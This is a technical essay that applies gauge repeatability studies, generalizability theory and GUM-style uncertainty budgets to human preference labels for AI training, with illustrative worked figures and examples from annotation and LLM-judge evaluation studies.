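A gauge study shows how much of the variation in a set of readings comes from the parts on the production line and how much from measuring them. In the standard design, three operators each measure the same ten parts twice, for a total of 60 readings. ASQ's *Gage Repeatability and Reproducibility*, a guide from a quality-management association, uses "reproducibility" only for the variation between the averages of different operators. A study is "crossed" when every operator measures every part, which allows an analyst to separate the sources of variation.

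For preference labels, pairs replace the parts and annotators replace the operators. Each annotator judges every pair at least twice, without knowing which pairs are repeats.

The choice of pairs affects how reliable annotators appear. Quality Magazine advises drawing parts at random instead of spacing them across the range, because gauge studies report measurement error relative to the variation between parts. Testing annotators on a hand-picked set of obvious wins for A and for B inflates that variation and makes the annotators look more reliable than they are on ordinary work. A developer who wants to draw conclusions about people who weren't in the study should also sample annotators at random, as JMP's *About the Gauge R&R Method* (2026) recommends for operators.

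Some measurements, such as finding the force that opens a bag of potato chips, destroy the part, so engineers can't repeat them on it. Instead, they measure several parts from one batch and treat them as the same part, which works only if the batch is uniform. A judgment is similarly hard to repeat when the annotator remembers the pair. Using a near-copy of the pair as the repeat would help, but it requires assuming that the copy deserves the same label.

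### Splitting the variance

Suppose annotators mark their preferences on a slider from −100 (B is far better) to +100 (A is far better). The score that annotator j gives pair i on occasion k is

y_ijk = μ + P_i + A_j + (PA)_ij + E_ijk

μ is the overall mean, and P_i is how much annotators in general favour response A on pair i. A_j is annotator j's lean towards response A on every pair, perhaps because it is always on the left. The interaction (PA)_ij is annotator j's particular view of pair i, which may arise because she knows the subject, or because she dislikes bullet points and one response is full of them. E_ijk is whatever changes between occasions. This is a random-effects model, which treats pairs and annotators as draws from larger populations and estimates the variance of each term.

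The following variances are illustrative, not measured:

| Source | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 400 | 20 |
| Annotators | 60 | 7.7 |
| Pair-by-annotator interaction | 240 | 15.5 |
| Repeats | 300 | 17.3 |

An analyst can recover the variance components by taking half the average squared difference between two scores. If one annotator judges the same pair twice, only the repeat variance remains, which is 300. If two annotators judge the same pair, only the pair's own term cancels, and the result is 600. Two annotators judging different pairs give the full 1,000, so the pair variance is 1,000 − 600 = 400. One annotator judging two different pairs gives 940, because only her general lean cancels, so the annotator variance is 1,000 − 940 = 60. Subtracting the repeat, pair and annotator variances from 1,000 leaves 240 for the interaction.

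The reliability of an average score is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between pairs. With n annotators who each judge the pair r times,

reliability = 400 / (400 + 60/n + 240/n + 300/(n × r))

One label has a reliability of 400/1,000 = 0.40. Six labels per pair can be much better or only a little better, depending on who gives them:

| Annotators | Judgements each | Error variance | Reliability |
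|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 350 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 3 | 200 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 2 | 150 | 0.73 |
| 6 | 1 | 100 | 0.80 |

Repeats average out only the last component. Even if one annotator judged the pair a thousand times, the ratio would not exceed 400/700, or 0.57. A developer buying training labels should therefore spend the money on new annotators. Repeats are useful for diagnosis because without them the 240 and the 300 merge into a single 540, and nobody can tell whether the annotators are erratic or hold steady but different views. Shorter sessions might make annotators less erratic but would not reduce steady differences between them.

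All of this assumes the measurand is the average preference of the whole population of annotators. If it is one annotator's preference, her general lean and her particular views are part of the signal, and only the variation between her repeated judgements is error. Her six judgements then have a reliability of 700/750, or 0.93, instead of 0.53.

Psychologists call this method generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and two co-authors introduced in 1963. A generalizability study estimates the components for single judgements, and a decision study uses them in a formula like the one above to predict the reliability of untested designs. For example, *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) predicts a coefficient of 0.81 when two people each mark two writing tasks per student, and 0.71 when two AI systems do.

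Analysts report one of two coefficients, which differ in whether they count annotator variance as error. The dependability coefficient counts it, as the formula here does. The generalizability coefficient leaves it out, which is right when the same annotators judge every pair and only the ranking of the pairs matters, since a lean that applies equally to every pair can't change their ranking. In the example, leaving it out raises the coefficient for six annotators from 0.80 to 0.82. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) reports both. Dependability suits preference labels better, because training uses which response each label favours, and a general lean towards A can switch a label from B to A.

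### When more items don't help

The emoji study by Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, turned this arithmetic on a benchmark of the researchers' own. Eight AI models summarised 290 Bangla sentences in emojis, and three fluent speakers rated every summary from one to five for how well it captured the emotion, 6,960 ratings in all. Here the thing under measurement is the model, so the relevant interaction is between models and annotators:

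G = σ²_s / (σ²_s + σ²_sr/n_r + σ²_ps/n_p + σ²_psr/(n_p × n_r))

The subscripts s, r and p stand for systems (the models), annotators and sentences, and n_r and n_p are the numbers of annotators and sentences. The second term in the bracket represents disagreement between annotators about which models are better, and it shrinks only as annotators are added. Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that, with three annotators, this term would keep G below 0.8, a conventional threshold, however many sentences were used.

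Under the usual analysis, which averages the annotators' scores and tests the models across sentences, 19 of the 28 differences between models were significant. None of them was significant when Sadab and Sakhawat treated the annotators as a sample from a larger population. Removing one annotator changed the top-ranked model in two cases out of three, and Claude-3-Haiku came first with one pair of annotators and last with another. The annotators disagreed partly over emojis, since one added about a third of a point for each extra emoji and another gave no credit for them.

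The reported G is 0.34 for the existing design, and an estimated 27 annotators would be needed to reach 0.8. Both figures look optimistic, because the mean square for differences between models (11.85) is smaller than the mean square for disagreement between annotators about models (20.25). The standard calculation subtracts the second from the first to estimate how much the models really differ, and here the result is negative. The data are compatible with all eight models being equally good, in which case no panel of any size could rank them.

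Three people rating emojis are a small and unusual sample, but it is common for a few annotators to rate many items. A developer who has a handful of annotators compare a new model with an old one on thousands of prompts will get a narrow confidence interval that describes those annotators and may not hold for a different group.

### Labels that are only A or B

Most preference data record a choice between answers rather than a position on a slider, and engineers have no single standard method for assessing measurements of this kind. *A comparison of methods for the evaluation of binary measurement systems* (van Wieringen and van den Heuvel, 2005) surveys the options for pass-or-fail inspection and favours a latent class model. *Measurement system analysis for binary data* (2008) develops such a model for objects without reference values. Like Dawid–Skene, a two-class version assumes that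 every object has one true label. This assumption suits checking a casting for cracks better than comparing two decent answers, where the preference may be slight.

The simplest statistic for binary repeats is self-agreement. Let q be the probability that a particular annotator chooses A on a particular pair. If her second answer doesn't depend on her first, she chooses A twice with probability q² and B twice with probability (1 − q)², so

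expected self-agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

If an annotator prefers one response to another with probability q and judges the pair twice independently, she makes the same choice both times with probability q² + (1 − q)². This is 0.5 when q is 0.5, 0.82 when q is 0.9, and 0.98 when q is 0.99. A one-point difference in Bradley–Terry scores means q = 0.73, so an annotator who followed that model exactly would contradict herself on 39 per cent of such pairs. The standard model therefore predicts some inconsistency, which need not mean the annotator was careless.

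Suppose every annotator has a 74 per cent chance of choosing A on the pair that splits 74 to 26. Each will agree with herself 0.74² + 0.26² = 62 per cent of the time, and with a colleague equally often. If instead 74 per cent of annotators firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B, agreement between colleagues is still 62 per cent, but self-agreement is 100 per cent. Only repeated labels from the same annotators can distinguish these two cases. Even repeated labels can't distinguish a firm preference from misreading the prompt the same way both times, or a weaker preference from random flips.

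Self-agreement averaged over many pairs also hides how consistency varies between pairs. A rate of 80 per cent could mean that the annotator chooses A with probability q = 0.89 (or 0.11) on every pair, or that the annotator is certain about 60 per cent of pairs and chooses A or B with equal probability on the other 40 per cent. If A and B are in random order, distinguishing these cases takes at least four judgements per pair. With four, two-two splits should occur on 6 per cent of pairs in the first case and 15 per cent in the second.

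To estimate all the components at once, an analyst can fit a logistic mixed model, which puts the random effects on the log-odds scale:

log-odds(annotator j chooses A on pair i) = μ + P_i + A_j + (PA)_ij

This is a generalized linear model, and *Gauge capability studies for attribute data* (Lyu and Chen, 2008) used the same broad family for factory inspections. With only the P_i term, it is the Bradley–Terry model, and P_i is the difference between the two responses' scores. The other terms let annotators differ. The formula has no E because chance enters when the annotator chooses. Equivalently, the annotator chooses A whenever the right-hand side plus random noise is above zero. The variance of that noise is fixed at π²/3, or 3.29, so the other variance components are relative to it. On this scale, the illustrative variances become 4.39 for pairs, 0.66 for annotators and 2.63 for the interaction.

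Recording a binary label instead of a slider position also lowers reliability. If the slider scores in the example follow a normal distribution centred on the tie, two labels agree with probability ½ + arcsin(c)/π, where c is the correlation between the underlying scores. For one annotator judging twice, c is 0.7, and she agrees with herself 75 per cent of the time. For two annotators, c is 0.4, and they agree 63 per cent of the time. A single binary label has a reliability of 0.26, compared with 0.40 for a slider score, so reaching 0.80 takes twelve annotators instead of six.

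### What agreement coefficients leave out

Dataset papers more often report a coefficient of agreement between annotators. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these statistics, sets out how they work. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement of two annotators, P_o, with the agreement P_e that they would reach by chance if each kept her overall proportions of A and B:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

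P_e is 0.5 when A and B are equally common, so agreement of 63 per cent gives a kappa of 0.26. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing labels. It equals 1 − D_o/D_e. Here D_o measures how much the annotators actually disagreed, and D_e how much they would disagree by chance. For slider scores, disagreement is the squared difference, and the example gives an alpha of 1 − 1,200/2,000 = 0.40, which is the reliability of a single label.

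Neither formula contains anything that compares an annotator with herself. The 540 units of variance that the interaction and the repeats contribute together can be divided in any proportion without changing alpha:

| Interaction variance | Repeat variance | Alpha | Six annotators, once each | One annotator, six times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 540 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 240 | 300 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
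| 0 | 540 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

In the top row, each annotator is perfectly consistent but judges many pairs differently from the others. In the bottom row, the annotators share one view, apart from their general leans, but apply it inconsistently. A developer who sees only the alpha can't tell which panel she has. The intraclass correlation, a coefficient for numerical ratings, is slightly more informative because some of its forms separate the annotators' general leans from everything else. But with one judgement per annotator per pair, every form still combines the annotator-pair interaction with the variation between repeats.

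Agreement coefficients also miss changes between one collection and the next. Alpha was 0.59 for both the original WS353 ratings and the first re-run, even though the average standard deviation grew from 1.7 to 2.06 and the ratings of some word pairs changed by five points.

Kappa depends on how the analyst codes the answers. Suppose two annotators each prefer the new model's response to the old one's on 90 per cent of pairs, independently of each other. They agree 82 per cent of the time. If the analyst codes their answers as "new" or "old", chance agreement is also 82 per cent and kappa is zero, because the annotators agree on which pairs are the exceptions no more often than chance would predict. If the analyst codes the same answers as "left" or "right", with the sides assigned at random, chance agreement is 50 per cent and kappa is 0.64, because the annotators' shared preference for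 the new model now counts as agreement beyond chance.

Different coefficients can give very different values for the same data. In the emoji study, the correlations between annotators were about 0.17, the intraclass correlation was 0.12 and alpha was 0.01. One annotator's average rating was 4.35 and another's was 2.86. The intraclass correlation and alpha count that gap as disagreement, but the correlations between annotators ignore it. James recommends publishing confidence intervals with any of these coefficients.

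### Designing the repeats

The delay before a repeat has to be long enough for the annotator to forget her answer but short enough that she still judges by the same standards. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) relied on gaps of weeks or months between recurrences of stock phrases in medieval Latin documents. Its one annotator corrected grammatical analyses of the documents and kept no record of earlier decisions. The paired decisions agreed between 99.3 and 100 per cent of the time, but the scheme allowed few choices, and the paper points out that a second annotator might have applied it differently.

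When annotators relabel items after a long gap, their changed labels could be random or the result of practice. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), annotators labelled social influence techniques in the same texts before and after the main job, and the researchers calculated agreement both between annotators and between each person's earlier and later labels. Using two gaps, perhaps a day and a month, would help to separate random changes from learning. Disagreement after a day is close to repeatability, and any further disagreement after a month suggests drift. The same study resampled whole texts, not individual labels, for its significance tests, because labels on one text are not independent. A study of preference labels should resample whole pairs for the same reason.

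Swapping the order of the responses on some repeats shows whether position affects an annotator's choices. An annotator who always picks the left response agrees with herself every time when the order stays the same and never when it is reversed. Smaller effects are harder to detect from self-agreement. Someone who chooses a response 80 per cent of the time when it is on the left and 60 per cent when it is on the right agrees with herself, on average, 60 per cent of the time in the same order and 56 per cent across orders. That 4-point gap is the square of the 20-point effect (0.2² = 0.04), so comparing the 80 and the 60 directly shows the effect more clearly. Measuring strict repeatability still requires some repeats in the original order, because a swap changes the conditions.

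Annotators shouldn't be able to recognise repeated items, because they may take more care over them or try to match their earlier answers. Neighbouring items may also affect a rating. Welty and colleagues point out that seeing "professor" with "botanist" may change how someone rates "professor" with "cucumber" straight afterwards, and in metrology such a change counts as a change of instrument. A repeat should therefore appear at a random place in the queue, among different pairs.

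The number of annotators usually limits the study more than the number of labels does. With three annotators, the 95 per cent interval for the standard deviation of their average scores runs from about half to more than six times the estimate, if the averages are normally distributed. With twelve annotators, it runs from about 0.7 to 1.7 times the estimate. Repeatability is easier to estimate precisely because results can be pooled. NIST's *Analysis of repeatability*, part of the US standards institute's handbook, pools twelve days of readings from an electrical probe. The daily standard deviations, each based on six readings, ranged from 0.036 to 0.104, too unstable to use alone. Averaging the variances gave a pooled standard deviation of 0.079. Similarly, if an annotator labels 200 pairs twice each and gives the same answer on 75 per cent of them, the uncertainty in that self-agreement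 rate is about six percentage points either way.

Varying the instructions or the interface as well quickly increases the number of labels a study needs. ASQ's example of an expanded gauge study reduces the number of parts to five to keep the total down, but with three operators, three gauges and two repeats it still needs 90 readings. Reading one version of the instructions can also affect how annotators apply the other, so half of them should start with each version.

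These calculations require the developer to know who gave each label. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) lists annotator identifiers and completion times among the information worth keeping with a dataset. The identifiers must also stay the same across batches. If a vendor issues new ones each month, an annotator's repeat looks like a second person's judgement. In the worked example, an analyst comparing such labels would average differences worth 300 with differences worth 600, and couldn't separate them afterwards.

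## Calibration and the uncertainty budget

A repeat-label study measures how much labels vary across the conditions it included. If every label came from one vendor working from one set of instructions, the scatter doesn't show how a second vendor's labels would have differed. Metrologists account for such differences in an uncertainty budget, a table that lists every source of uncertainty in a result, with its size and its effect. They also calibrate, which can expose a bias that repeated measurements don't reveal.

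Sources of uncertainty that repeated measurements don't reveal can contribute more than the scatter between those measurements. In an example budget from Piano, the instrument's calibration accounts for 68 per cent of the variance and repeatability for 30 per cent.

### The GUM procedure

The working rules are in JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), a lightly corrected version of the original 1995 guide. An analyst who follows them takes these steps:

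1. Define the measurand closely enough that, for the purpose at hand, it has only one value.
2. Write the measurement model f, with every input and every correction that could matter.
3. List the sources of uncertainty. JCGM's checklist includes an incomplete definition, an unrepresentative sample, personal bias in reading an instrument, and inexact reference standards.
4. Correct any known bias, and keep the uncertainty of the correction. JCGM advises against leaving a known bias in place and widening the interval to cover it.
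5. Give each input a standard uncertainty, u(xᵢ), by Type A or Type B evaluation.
6. Work out each input's sensitivity coefficient, cᵢ, which is the change in the result per unit change in that input (the partial derivative of f).
7. Combine the uncertainties.
8. Multiply the combined figure by a coverage factor k, and report the result as y ± U with the value of k. When the result is roughly normal, k = 2 gives an interval with about 95 per cent coverage.

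The combination rule in step 7 is

u_c² = Σ cᵢ² u(xᵢ)² + 2 Σ cᵢ cⱼ u(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The second sum runs over every pair of different inputs, and u(xᵢ, xⱼ) is their covariance, which is the product of their standard uncertainties and their correlation. If the inputs are independent, this sum is zero and the combined uncertainty is the square root of a sum of squares. The largest components have the most influence because each component is squared. For example, uncertainties of 3 and 1 combine to 3.2, and halving the smaller one only reduces the total to 3.0.

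The rule treats a leftover bias like random scatter. The vendor's actual bias is fixed but unknown, and the standard uncertainty describes how far from zero it might plausibly be.

### A budget for one claim

Suppose a developer wants to claim that 58 per cent of target users prefer concise answers. She has 2,000 labels from 40 annotators, 50 each, on pairs where one response is more concise than the other. These figures are illustrative.

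The claim could be about the share of users who choose concise responses more often than not, or the share of all choices that go to concise responses. If users' individual rates of choosing the concise response are normally distributed with a mean of 58 per cent and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, then 79 per cent of users choose it more often than not. The labels estimate the share of choices directly, so the measurand here is the probability that a randomly chosen user, shown a random pair of this kind, picks the more concise response.

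The model starts from the observed share S, subtracts a correction for the order of the responses, and adds three unknown differences:

Y = S − 0.4H + D₁ + D₂ + D₃

D₁ is the difference between these 40 annotators and the vendor's whole workforce. D₂ is the difference between this combination of vendor and instructions and other equally reasonable ones. D₃ is the difference between annotators in general and users. The best estimate of each is zero, but each is uncertain.

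H is the order effect. By accident, the concise response came first in 70 per cent of the pairs and second in 30 per cent. In a separate test with about 1,100 labels, a response's share rose by 3 points when it came first and fell by 3 when it came second. The raw share was therefore too high by (0.7 − 0.3) × 3 = 1.2 points, and correcting for this reduces it from 59.2 to 58.0. The standard uncertainty of H from the test is 1.5 points. With a sensitivity coefficient of 0.4, H contributes 0.6 points to the uncertainty of the corrected share.

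The remaining components come from different kinds of evidence:

- **Sampling.** For 2,000 independent choices, √(0.58 × 0.42 / 2,000) is 1.1 points.
- **Annotators.** Personal rates with a standard deviation of 10 points give 10/√40 = 1.6. The 40 observed rates would spread more widely, by about 12 points, because each rests on only 50 labels. Using 12 here would count the sampling error twice, a mistake that JCGM warns about.
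- **Instructions and vendor.** In an earlier, much larger trial, four combinations of vendor and instructions gave shares of 55, 57, 58 and 61 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.5. The project used only one combination, so there is nothing to average.
- **Annotator pool versus users.** The developer has no direct data. She judges that the two groups differ by at most 4 points in either direction, with every value in that range equally likely, which gives 4/√3 = 2.3.

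| Source | Evaluation | Contribution (points) | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Type A | 1.1 | 8% |
| Annotators | Type A | 1.6 | 16% |
| Instructions and vendor | Type A, earlier trial | 2.5 | 40% |
| Residual order effect | Type A, separate test | 0.6 | 2% |
| Annotator pool versus users | Type B | 2.3 | 34% |
| Combined | | 4.0 | 100% |

With k = 2, the result is 58 ± 8 per cent, a range of 50 to 66 that only just includes an even split. An analyst who considered only sampling would have reported 58 ± 2 per cent, well clear of an even split.

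More labels would hardly change this, as the effect of some alternatives shows:

| Change to the project | Combined uncertainty | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.96 | ±7.9 |
| 4,000 labels, same 40 annotators | 3.88 | ±7.8 |
| 4,000 labels, 80 annotators | 3.71 | ±7.4 |
| 2,000 labels, split across four vendor-and-instruction combinations | 3.31 | ±6.6 |
| Evidence that halves the pool-versus-users component | 3.42 | ±6.8 |
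| The last two together | 2.65 | ±5.3 |

Splitting the same 2,000 labels across four combinations does more than buying another 2,000, though it means managing more contracts.

The coverage factor, k, is slightly too small because the largest uncertainty component is estimated from only four results. The usual calculation of k for such cases, described in NIST Technical Note 1297, gives about 2.1 for 95 per cent coverage, which widens the interval to ±8.3.

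The pool-versus-users row is a guess, which could make the total look more precise than it is. If the limit should have been 8 points instead of 4, the interval is ±11. But leaving the row out amounts to guessing zero, and a reader who disagrees with the 4 can replace it. The budget cannot include a source of error that nobody thought of. JCGM acknowledges that an unrecognised bias adds to the error without appearing in the stated uncertainty.

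The combination rule also relies on a straight-line approximation to the model. The approximation is exact here because the model only adds and subtracts. But for a share of 95 per cent, an interval of ±8 percentage points would extend above 100 per cent. The usual alternative is a Monte Carlo calculation, which draws each input at random from its assumed distribution, computes the result, and repeats the process many thousands of times. JCGM uses that method as the reference for checking the simpler rule.

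### Errors that move together

The budget assumes independent components, but the vendor also recruits the annotators. If those annotators were unusually impatient readers, the vendor row and the pool-versus-users row would shift in the same direction. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two, the covariance term adds 2 × 0.5 × 2.5 × 2.3 = 5.75 to the variance, and the interval grows from ±7.9 to ±9.3.

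JCGM gives the example of a laboratory that calibrates ten 1,000-ohm resistors against the same standard resistor, which has an uncertainty of 0.1 ohm, and connects them in series. Any error in the standard affects all ten resistors in the same way, so the total has an uncertainty of 1 ohm. Treating the errors as independent would give 0.32 ohm. Similarly, forty annotators who learned the task from one ambiguous instruction can share an error, and treating their errors as independent would then understate the uncertainty of their combined labels.

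Errors shared by two measurements matter less when the claim is about the difference between them. Suppose the same 40 annotators, under the same instructions, label 2,000 new pairs six months later and the share falls from 58 to 53 per cent. Both figures contain the vendor, pool and annotator errors, which cancel if they haven't changed. Only the sampling error remains, at √2 × 1.1 = 1.6 points, so the drop of 5 ± 3 points is fairly secure even though neither share is known to better than about 8 points.

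If the developer had changed vendors in the meantime, the annotator and vendor components would count twice, once for each figure. The uncertainty of the difference would then be at least √(2 × (1.1² + 1.6² + 2.5²)) = 4.5 points. A drop of 5 ± 9 points could be entirely due to the new vendor.

### Does the GUM apply to categories?

The objection that a label is only a category is stronger against the GUM, because its rules are for quantities. *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (Bilson, Cox and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for AI classifiers, such as a program that uses satellite data to decide whether a patch of ground is forest or cropland. Those two labels have no meaningful average or standard deviation.

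Their answer is to state a probability for every class. This set of probabilities does the job that a probability distribution does for a length or a mass. Analysts may want to boil it down to a single figure between 0 (certain) and 1 (no idea), but the candidates disagree. For probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, the entropy is 0.81, the index of qualitative variation is 0.75, and three other measures give 0.50. Bilson and colleagues therefore recommend carrying the full set of probabilities into any later calculation. If class k has probability p_k and leads to a result with mean μ_k and standard deviation σ_k, then

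mean = Σ p_k μ_k

variance = Σ p_k (σ_k² + μ_k²) − mean²

Preference labels can be treated this way by assigning 1 to the concise response and 0 to the other, with no further uncertainty in either value. The mean is then p and the variance is p(1 − p). With p = 0.58 and 2,000 labels, the standard uncertainty of the mean is 1.1 percentage points, as in the first row of the budget. Although each label is a category, the share of labels favoring a response is an ordinary quantity, and most claims about preferences are about such shares.

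The framework also fits preferences less well because their probabilities may not express doubt about a fact. A patch of ground is either forest or not, so a probability of 0.58 that it is forest does express such doubt. But the proportion of people who would choose one response may itself be the quantity being measured. When only a distribution can represent a phenomenon, JCGM treats the quantities that describe that distribution as the measurands. A proportion of 58 per cent is then the measured value and needs its own uncertainty, here ±8 percentage points.

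Metrologists haven't agreed on whether assigning something to a category counts as "measurement", though the arithmetic is the same either way. The VIM limits the term to quantities, but Bilson and colleagues report that some publications from NIST and New Zealand's national laboratory use it for categories too.

### Reference pairs

Items with agreed answers are the closest thing annotators have to test weights. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (2020) recommends that at least 5 per cent of an annotator's work be "gold" tasks of this kind, which she can't tell from the rest.

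Five per cent of 2,000 labels is 100 gold tasks. If the annotators get 90 of them right, the estimated flip rate is 10 per cent with a standard uncertainty of 3 percentage points, which is good enough for a rough correction. But each of the 40 annotators has seen only two or three gold tasks, far too few to judge annotators individually.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the Community Alignment preference dataset, used more frequent checks. In the training phase, 9.4 per cent of tasks were attention tests, and a queue of work could move to the main phase only after annotators had passed at least 85 per cent of its tests. In the main phase, annotators wrote a reason for 28 per cent of their choices, and the team removed people who repeatedly gave poor reasons or appeared to be using AI to write them.

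In metrological terms these are acceptance tests, which decide whose labels to keep. Calibration would go on to correct the labels that remain. If the measurand is what annotators meant to choose, and they flip 10 per cent of their labels, the earlier flip formula runs backwards:

p = (0.58 − 0.10) / (1 − 2 × 0.10) = 0.60

The sensitivity to the flip rate is only 0.25 here, so 3 points of doubt about it add 0.75 points to the result. The correction also multiplies any error in the observed share by 1.25. (The worked budget left flips alone, which is right if the measurand is what people actually choose, slips included.)

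This correction assumes that annotators slip as often on ordinary pairs as on gold ones. Piano describes the same condition in engineering. Under the international standard ISO 15530-3, an engineer measures a calibrated reference object with the same machine, strategy and environment as the real part, and the method works only if the object closely resembles the part. Gold pairs usually don't resemble ordinary pairs closely enough, because people agree on an answer most readily when the pair is easy. If the flip rate on ordinary pairs were 20 per cent instead of 10, the corrected share would be 63 per cent.

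The satellite example from Bilson and colleagues shows how selective a trusted set can be. They used as known answers only patches of a Scottish landscape whose class had stayed the same for three years and which an earlier classifier had labelled with more than 95 per cent probability. That left 4.7 per cent of the area. Their classifier got 1.2 per cent of its test patches wrong in the year it was trained on and 5.7 per cent in the next. Since all the test patches came from this easy 4.7 per cent, neither figure is a good guide to the classifier's accuracy on the rest of the landscape.

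### Drift and changes of vendor

A calibration goes out of date as the instrument changes. Laboratories therefore measure the same object, called a check standard, repeatedly and plot the readings on a control chart. Readings outside the chart's limits, usually three standard deviations either side of the average, need an explanation. NIST's *SOP 29* (2019), a procedure for calibration laboratories, also uses the check-standard data in the uncertainty budget.

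*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) recommends that annotators who label the sentiment of tweets start each new batch with a small fixed set of tweets from the training batch. The paper warns that agreement averaged over a whole campaign can look good even when the last batches are badly degraded.

Detecting a smaller drift requires a larger fixed set. Suppose annotators change their answer on 20 per cent of repeated pairs, equally often in each direction. The share of concise choices on n repeated pairs then varies between batches with a standard deviation of √(0.20/n), which is 2 points for 500 pairs. With limits at three standard deviations, the chart flags shifts of more than 6 points. Catching a 4-point shift takes about 1,100 pairs. Annotators can't remember fresh pairs, but using them in each batch would be less sensitive, because 500 fresh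 pairs give a standard deviation of 3.1 points. A large stock of check pairs, rotated so that nobody sees the same one often, is a reasonable compromise.

A small study of a related task shows how easily hidden repeats can miss drift. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators judged whether examples of a rhetorical device in research papers were annoying. One annotator's rate of "annoying" labels on 2026 papers rose from 5.6 to 10.0 per cent between two batches labelled on different days, with no trend within either batch. The 80 hidden repeats gave little sign of this rise. The annotator kept the same label on 67 of them and changed only two to "annoying". But a shift of 4.4 points would be expected to change only three or four labels in 80, even if every repeat had spanned the two batches. The researchers note that the items came in random order,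 so drift affects comparisons between groups of papers less than it affects the absolute rates.

The mix of annotators can also change even if no individual annotator does. In *What's Mine becomes Yours* (2024), a study of paraphrases in news interviews, later recruits passed fewer quality checks and took longer. The researchers couldn't explain why, and recruited everyone at once in later studies. Recruiting everyone at once removes this variation from the dataset, but the result then depends on who was available that week.

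When annotation instructions change, old labels need to be converted to the new standard. *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023) calls the resulting shift "annotation drift" and recommends defining a procedure for the conversion. For preference labels, a developer could have annotators judge 500 pairs under both sets of instructions and compare the preference shares. If a quarter of the labels change, the difference between the shares has a standard uncertainty of 2.2 percentage points, which should be included in the uncertainty budget whenever old and new labels are compared.

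Laboratories test their uncertainty budgets by measuring the same object and comparing results. JCGM says it plans a part of the GUM on the statistics of such interlaboratory studies, but it is not yet available. A developer could do the same for labels by sending the same pairs to several vendors. Suppose one vendor returns a share of 61 per cent and another 55 per cent, each with a standard uncertainty of 1.9 points from sampling and annotators together. The difference of 6 points is larger than twice its standard uncertainty, 2 × √2 × 1.9 = 5.4, so those two sources don't fully explain it and the budget needs a row for variation between vendors.

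The comparison can't show which vendor is right. If both recruited from the same online platforms, they could share the same bias, so agreement between them would also be weak evidence that either is right.

### References without a correct answer

Most preference pairs have no agreed answer, and those that do mostly involve a factual question or one response that is clearly better. A developer can still find or make references for parts of the problem.

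The cleanest calibration check is a pair of identical responses. Annotators who must choose between them should pick each side half the time, so any consistent departure from 50 per cent is bias from position or layout. Like reading an empty scale, this check gives only the zero point.

A developer can also make pairs of responses with a known difference, for instance by inserting a factual error into a copy of a response. If the label is meant to record accuracy, the original should win. Padding a response with empty sentences tests for a bias towards length in the same way. Each test covers one kind of difference. To use the size of the effect for a correction, a developer has to assume that annotators react to inserted faults as they do to natural ones.

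A third option is to adopt the verdict of a panel, such as the developer's own researchers, as the reference. Physicists do something comparable with voltage. JCGM describes a voltage standard whose relative uncertainty is 2 parts in 100 million when a laboratory expresses it against an agreed conventional value, and 40 parts in 100 million when expressed in SI volts. The first figure is smaller because the laboratory has in effect redefined the measurand as a ratio to the convention. A panel's verdicts can likewise make labels from different months and vendors comparable, but they don't establish how the panel's judgments relate to those of users. A rule in ISO 33406:2024, an international standard on reference materials for categories, would help here. As Bilson and colleagues summarise it, when a producer assigns a category by comparison with an existing reference, the documentation should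 name that reference. Under this rule, the documentation for a dataset with gold answers would have to identify whose answers they are.

For a claim about a population, the population is the reference. The developer in the worked example could show pairs to a random sample of users. But 400 users making one choice each would give a standard uncertainty of 2.5 points, no better than her guess of 2.3, and halving the 2.3 would take about 1,800 users. With a sample that large, she would hardly need the annotators for this claim. The user sample would still be worth collecting once if the gap between annotators and users proved stable enough to correct other results from the same workforce.

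### The nearest existing practice

AI researchers have begun to draw up budgets of this kind for evaluations, where the measurand is a model's score. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) presents the most complete one, using a method called Total Evaluation Error. The method uses the variance components of a generalizability study, with AI models as judges instead of annotators.

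In Messing's main demonstration, three AI judges decided whether 141 responses to hazardous prompts were safe. Each judge assessed every response eight times under each combination of five wordings of the judging instructions and three temperature settings, which control how random a model's output is. The 50,760 calls cost about $12. The interaction between responses and judges was the largest component, at 43.9 per cent of the variance, meaning that the judges disagreed more about which responses were unsafe than about how many were. Wording and temperature each contributed less than 5 per cent. The wordings were paraphrases by a single AI model, though, and Messing treats their contribution as a lower limit.

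Intervals calculated without these sources of uncertainty were too narrow. On the safety task, these nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the right value 80 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for the full method. On a task that involved rating political ideology on a scale, the figures were 49 and 93 per cent.

The variance estimates can also guide spending. Using three judges and three wordings, once each, would cut the standard error by 49 per cent at nine times the cost of a single judge and wording. The full design would cost 120 times as much and cut it by only another 3 per cent. Doubling the number of responses would reduce the variance by 38.7 per cent, whereas doubling the labels in the worked budget for concise answers reduces the variance there by 4 per cent. Much of this difference comes from how each analysis classifies its sources of uncertainty. Messing treats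 the judges as fixed choices by the researcher, whose overall strictness an analyst should report separately. The judges then add to the standard error only through their disagreement over particular responses, which averages out as responses are added. The worked budget treats the vendor as one draw from many possible vendors, and a vendor's general lean doesn't average out as labels are added. A developer who only wants to know what this vendor's annotators prefer could remove the vendor row from the budget.

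The percentages also depend on the scale. When Messing analysed the same safety data on the log-odds scale, the interaction's share rose from 44 to 87 per cent, mainly because 94 per cent of the responses were safe. The ranking of the sources stayed the same, but the figures don't transfer to other data.

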